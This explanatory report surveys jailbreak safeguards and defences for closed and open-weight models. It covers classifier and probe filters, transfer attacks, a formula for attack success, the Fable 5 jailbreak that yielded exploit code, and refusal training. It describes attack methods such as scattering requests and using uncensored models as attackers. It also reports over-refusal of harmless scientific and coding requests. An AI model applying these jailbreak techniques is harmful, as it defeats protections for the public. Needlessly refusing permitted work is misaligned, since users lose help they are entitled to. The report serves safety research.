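Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer.

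Attackers later found gaps in the design. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the filters could miss a request scattered in pieces through a longer text, or an answer that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Disguises like these also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another.

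Anthropic's answer was a filter that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the developers added a cheaper first check. In the latest version, the first check is a probe that reads the main model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

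Combining the classifier and the probe works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The classifier evaluates the text, while the probe uses the main model's internal response to it, so a disguise that gets past one may not get past the other.

| Filters | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computation, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
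|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

(A high-risk jailbreak got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.)

The newer systems seem more secure than the first. At the first system's rate, the attempts on the other three would have produced about 19 high-risk jailbreaks, but the attackers found 8. The comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between rounds. There were too few jailbreaks to rank the newer systems. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce fewer than two high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only one with the probe may have been luck.

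More determined attackers have done better than these participants. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues found that a well-resourced automated search could get past the filters on three Claude models with little loss in the models' ability.

### What filters cost honest users

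The first version that Anthropic considered practical raised refusals on its consumer service by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The latest version refuses about one request in 2,000 and increases computation by about 1%. But biologists and chemists will probably meet more refusals than other users, because in tests the probe was more likely than the text classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

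Hacking requests are especially hard to filter, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. For Fable 5, Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin by blocking many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still get nothing dangerous. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

If a score counted only blocked attacks, a host could raise it by making this margin as wide as possible. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

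Computing demands may rise again as models do more work with outside tools. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power.

### Attacks that start on open models

The host of a closed model can watch every attempt to attack it, so an attacker may develop the attack on an open model first. When an attack developed on one model also works on another, researchers call this transfer. Attacks can transfer because developers train their models on similar text and similar examples of refusal, which leaves the models with similar gaps.

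Developers block jailbreak prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues took techniques from public sources and wrote new prompts with them. Some of these techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only on one model or in some domains.

An open model can also carry out the attack by writing a prompt, reading the refusal and trying again. Closed models often refuse to do this, but an open model with its refusals removed does not. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard. Automated attackers that adapt their prompts after each refusal still get harmful answers from recent closed models, more easily on some subjects than others.

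How well one model can jailbreak another depends on the abilities of both. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human attackers and allowing up to 25 tries.

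They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and for a typical target the attack success rate s follows

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target have equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker scoring 85% against a target scoring 62% would succeed about 80% of the time. With the scores reversed, the rate drops to about 5%.

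Every closed reasoning model in the study was more capable than any of the attackers, and a curve fitted to open Qwen2.5 models predicted the closed models' resistance fairly well. Open models have improved a lot since then, so an unchanged closed model that resisted the attackers of 2025 may now face much stronger ones. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest existing services whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

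Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with those in science and mathematics. The researchers suggest that persuasion may explain this, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

A model's exam score only partly predicts how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted much better than the formula predicts, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general pattern. This is further evidence that alignment training can matter more than ability.

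The formula also seems to conflict with Davies's finding that a model's ability only weakly predicts its resistance to jailbreaks. The difference may be due to the attackers, since Panfilov and colleagues used models that were often weaker than their targets, while UK AISI used skilled people looking for universal jailbreaks. Greater ability may be enough to protect a model from a clumsy attacker, but stopping an expert seems to take safeguards built for the purpose. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, but they treat a person's skill as fixed, even though people learn from each success.

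### Retraining a closed model

Some developers sell fine-tuning for their closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them without handing over the weights. Harmful examples can remove the copy's refusals, as they can with an open model.

The host still has more control than the developer of an open model. It can inspect the training examples, test the retrained copy before anyone uses it, and keep its usual filters in place. Inspecting the examples alone isn't enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that retraining on harmless material can also weaken refusals. The filters matter most, because they still work when the model has stopped refusing.

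### After a failure

A host that learns of a jailbreak can block the technique, ban the accounts that use it, or withdraw the model. Fable 5 was both withdrawn and repaired in June 2026, although the US government forced the withdrawal.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

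Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic has an interest in playing the incident down, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code.

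Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the situation a fragile truce. The new filter reached every customer at once, but it also made the service flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

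Withdrawing a model hurts more people than repairing it does. The trusted partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws were among those who lost access in June. A host would therefore want to reserve withdrawal for serious jailbreaks, but developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which ones were serious.

Anthropic has since proposed four questions for judging them:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
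- How many kinds of task does it unlock?
- How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own scale, modelled on the ratings that security experts give to software flaws. Under the first of Anthropic's questions, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less serious as open models catch up, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

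A provider can only ban attackers it notices. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut them down, and it admits that this hurts its relations with customers. It considers monitoring necessary because it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

A banned attacker can still try another company's model. FAR.AI therefore argues in its launch post that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest advanced model attackers can reach. In July 2026, someone turned away by Anthropic or OpenAI could have switched to Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

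## Can open models be made harder to jailbreak?

The developer of an open-weight model has to build any lasting protection into the weights before release. Several kinds of training now make open models much harder to jailbreak with a prompt, but they usually also make the models refuse more harmless requests. Protecting a model from someone who retrains it is far harder, and the most promising method so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

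### Recovering after a harmful start

Ordinary alignment training mostly changes the first words of a reply, so a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. Recovery training adds examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then turns to refusal. If x is a harmful request, ordinary training raises the probability of a refusal y given x. Recovery training also raises

P(y | x, y′₁, …, y′ₖ)

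which is the probability of refusing after the first k tokens of a harmful answer y′. Qi and colleagues used this method to protect Llama 2 against prefills.

Recovery training helps some models more than others. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery-trained versions of five open chat models (2 to 14 billion parameters) against six kinds of jailbreak prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 2.2% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma-2-9B.

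Recovery training also made some models less useful. Llama 3 originally answered 49 of 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, but only 13 after recovery training.

### Refusing without the refusal signal

Many jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a method that trains a model to refuse while that direction is removed. Removing the direction simulates the effect of jailbreak prompts, so the method doesn't need a collection of them.

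Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and h the model's activation at some layer and token. Removing the direction replaces h with

h′ = h − (r · h) r

where r · h measures how strongly the direction is present. DeepRefusal picks each layer with probability p, then picks each token position within those layers with probability p. The direction therefore disappears from about p² of the places where it could occur, or a quarter of them if p is 0.5. The gaps fall in different places each time, so the model can't learn to depend on the signal at any one layer or token. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which adds recovery training to the mix.

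Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across four families of open models and six attacks, with little loss of ability. Coalson and Hong found a smaller reduction of about 88% across five models, from an average success rate of 28.4% to 3.3%. They also found that the share of harmless questions resembling harmful ones that the models answered fell from 92% to 60%.

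### Building several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong argue that strengthening one refusal mechanism still leaves a single point of failure. Other directions also contribute to refusal, but in the four models they examined, removing just one direction made harmful answers far more common. They call such models "fail-open", like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. They want models to be "fail-closed", so that they still refuse when part of the mechanism stops working.

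Their training runs for ten rounds. In the first, they find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. The model has to learn to refuse in another way, which creates a second direction. They then remove both directions, train again, and continue until they have removed ten.

Keeping the earlier directions removed during training is important because the model could otherwise rely on them again. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions after this training raised the harmful answer rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model whose training had removed only the latest direction each time, the rate rose from 0% to 97%.

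Extra refusal mechanisms help only if an attack can't disable them together. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of disabling each of three mechanisms, any one of which is enough for a refusal. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. If anything that disables one also disables the others, the attack still works 20% of the time.

The trained Llama model falls in between. Jailbreak prompts weakened its first five directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack shut off all five. The other five directions were hardly active on harmful prompts, so ten rounds of training didn't produce ten working safeguards of this kind. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

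The table gives averages over the five models. Two of the methods train a model to behave safely while an optimizer changes either its input or its internal activations in the way most likely to produce harmful answers.

| Extra training | Attack success rate | Harmless lookalike questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92% |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 59% |
| Disturbed inputs | 4.5% | 46% |
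| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 60% |
| Disturbed activations | 2.1% | 61% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 80% |

The gap of 0.44 percentage points between fail-closed training and the closest alternative narrowly missed statistical significance. Fail-closed training has a more convincing advantage on harmless questions, though the models still refused more of them after training than before. Llama 2 answered 72% of those questions originally and 46% afterwards. One attack still worked on 21.5% of harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B.

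Most developers have the resources to use this method. Each round uses about 10,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with a model's original training data, and a version that adjusted only about 5% as many parameters worked about as well.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

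Many of the 12 defences were designed to stop prompt injection, so the results don't all apply to refusal training. The most relevant is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful content, so that it can't produce a useful answer. The adapted attack succeeded against it 100% of the time. Another jailbreak defence, which adds optimized instructions to the prompt, failed 96% to 98% of the time.

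Nasr and colleagues blame training against a fixed set of attacks. Image recognition researchers had already found that such training gives little protection against new attacks. Their models became robust only when they searched for new attacks during training, and only against the types of attack they searched for.

Fail-closed training is somewhat like that approach, because each round targets the model's current weak point. Coalson and Hong's test was also harder than a fixed list of prompts, since three of their six attacks searched for new prompts against each defended model. But these were general-purpose attacks run with their usual settings. Nobody had redesigned them to suppress several refusal directions at once, which someone with the weights could try. The 1.6% figure is therefore good evidence of how the defense handles existing attacks, but only weak evidence for future ones.

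People may also find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, but for each test, at least one participant succeeded.

The adapted attacks were given plenty of computing power because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that made jailbreaking take a hundred times more computation would still have counted as broken, though it might deter most casual users. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking simple attacks, and the same is presumably true of refusal training. They urge researchers to publish defences in a form that others can easily attack, and open-weight models suit this well.

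### A trade-off between safety and usefulness

No test can prove that a model will resist every future attack, and perfect resistance may not be possible even in theory. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model cannot have one kind of perfect resistance and still behave as its developer wants on harmless requests.

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, so researchers can treat a prompt as a point in space. Moving the point slightly may change how the model interprets the request, how likely it is to answer, or both. Chen and colleagues define a refusal-escape direction as a movement that makes the model more likely to answer without changing its interpretation of the request as harmful.

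In the simplest case, let g be the direction that increases the inclination to answer fastest, and let U contain the directions that alter the harmful interpretation. The escape direction is what remains of g after subtracting the part that lies in U:

R = g − proj_U(g)

Suppose the space has two dimensions and the interpretation depends only on the first. If g is (3, 4), then R is (0, 4), and an attacker can move along the second dimension to get an answer without making the request look any less harmful. If g is (3, 0), then R is zero and the attacker can't do this.

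The theorem concerns whether training can make R zero for every prompt in a harmful region. It relies on these assumptions:

- Throughout that region, the model interprets the prompt as having the attacker's harmful aim. At each point, only movements with a component in some nonzero set of directions, U, have an immediate effect on that interpretation.
- The harmful region lies inside a larger connected region where the relevant functions are real-analytic. This is a strong form of smoothness, in which a function's values on any small open patch determine its values everywhere else in the region.
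- The larger region also contains an open region of harmless prompts.
- The model's attention and feed-forward components must cancel every escape direction on the harmful prompts and also produce the intended behaviour on the harmless ones.
- The function that these components need for the first task differs from the one they need for the second.

Under these assumptions, no setting of the model's parameters can do both tasks exactly. Because of the strong smoothness, components that compute the cancelling function on the harmful prompts must also compute it on the harmless ones, where the developer needs a different function. Similarly, a polynomial that equals x² between 0 and 1 can't equal x between 2 and 3.

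The trade-off depends on the last assumption, that every useful model needs two different functions, which Chen and colleagues don't prove. The theorem also rules out only exact success. A polynomial can come as close as we like to x² on the first interval and to x on the second, and a model might similarly make its escape directions very small while staying useful. The theorem is therefore compatible with the low attack rates of fail-closed training.

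A mathematical escape direction may not correspond to any text a user can type, and a small shift towards answering may not produce an answer. The theorem also doesn't cover external filters, or models that lack the knowledge an attacker wants.

Chen and colleagues looked for escape directions in five open models and found that these directions accounted for most of the shift from refusing to answering in successful jailbreaks. But they had no direct measure of harmful interpretation. They assumed that a model's response to the plain request depended entirely on harmful interpretation, which makes the escape direction zero at that starting point by definition, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

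### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can recover it. If the model never learned the relevant facts, a jailbreak may still get it to answer, but the answer will be a guess.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing biology with some bearing on weapons from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list of suspect words. If it found at least two, a classifier checked whether the document was about the unwanted subject. The word search cleared more than 90% of documents without the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

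A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They scored at about chance on the unwanted subject when the test evaluated each answer separately, without showing the models the alternatives. But the questions covered harmless background knowledge, and answering them is much easier than helping someone make a weapon.

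Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works differently for the two because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. A filtered model would therefore still need refusal training against harms that take no specialist knowledge, such as harassment.

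A user can also supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool might find such passages itself. The researchers point out that the user could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model helps. That limit is reassuring when one document contains the whole answer, but less so when the model has to combine and explain several.

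Adding Circuit Breakers made the filtered models much worse at using supplied passages. Mixing deliberately false biology documents into the training text did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

How much data a developer removes also matters. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. This is not surprising if the important facts appear in many documents, since a fact found in a thousand would still appear in about five hundred.

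### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried a similar approach with hacking, on a far larger model. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 a great deal further, and noticed that this was steadily improving the model's ability to exploit software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

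Moonshot then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
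| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, which undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro also inherited whatever K3 had learned in its original training. The test supplied the source code and a hint, so the model didn't have to know about each flaw in advance.

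Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing an open model that advanced the overall frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the result is broadly consistent with Moonshot's claim that its model lagged. But Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro.

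### When the user can retrain the model

Once a user has the weights, the only protections left are those inside the model. Recovery training can still help against prefills, and DeepRefusal and fail-closed training were also built to withstand the loss of a refusal direction. Retraining is harder to defend against, because it can change the behaviour that all three methods teach. Xie and colleagues state that retraining is outside the scope of DeepRefusal.

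Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for retraining. The developer imitates an attacker by retraining a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. If θ stands for the original weights and A(θ) for the weights after the imitated attack, the developer tries to minimize

harm(A(θ)) + λ × loss of usefulness(θ)

where λ sets how much usefulness matters. The weakness is that a real attacker may use different data or settings, or simply train for longer.

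Attempts to make open models harder to jailbreak have mostly failed so far. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, a well-known method, because earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent. They note that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred training steps. The hardened Llama models in the 21-model tampering study did no better. Circuit Breakers, another method, quickly lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

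Filtering the original training data held up much better. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject they had filtered out, and the models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Retraining on Wikipedia restored none of the missing knowledge. This is the best evidence that any safeguard can survive when someone has the weights, though it comes from small models and one area of biology.

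The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker who could run it could probably keep it going for longer. Good training text may be harder to get. The research collection that O'Brien and colleagues used contains fairly harmless material, and it cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. Assembling truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. However, no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents containing the answers.

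### Testing the misused model before release

A developer that expects attackers to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker who had specialist skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

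Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges.

Testing only the released model would have given a very different impression. On one set of biology questions, it scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the hostile training it scored higher than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

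The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. The two did about equally well on outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

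OpenAI also compared gpt-oss, after hostile training, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that it added little to the biological help already available. OpenAI hadn't given those models the same training, so the comparison may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Such a test estimates how much harm a model could do once its refusals are gone, which attack success rates don't measure. It doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak, and its result can go out of date, because the released weights stay available and attackers may later have better training methods and data than OpenAI had in 2025. Better refusal training wouldn't change the result, so a developer whose model failed the test would have to remove more of the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.
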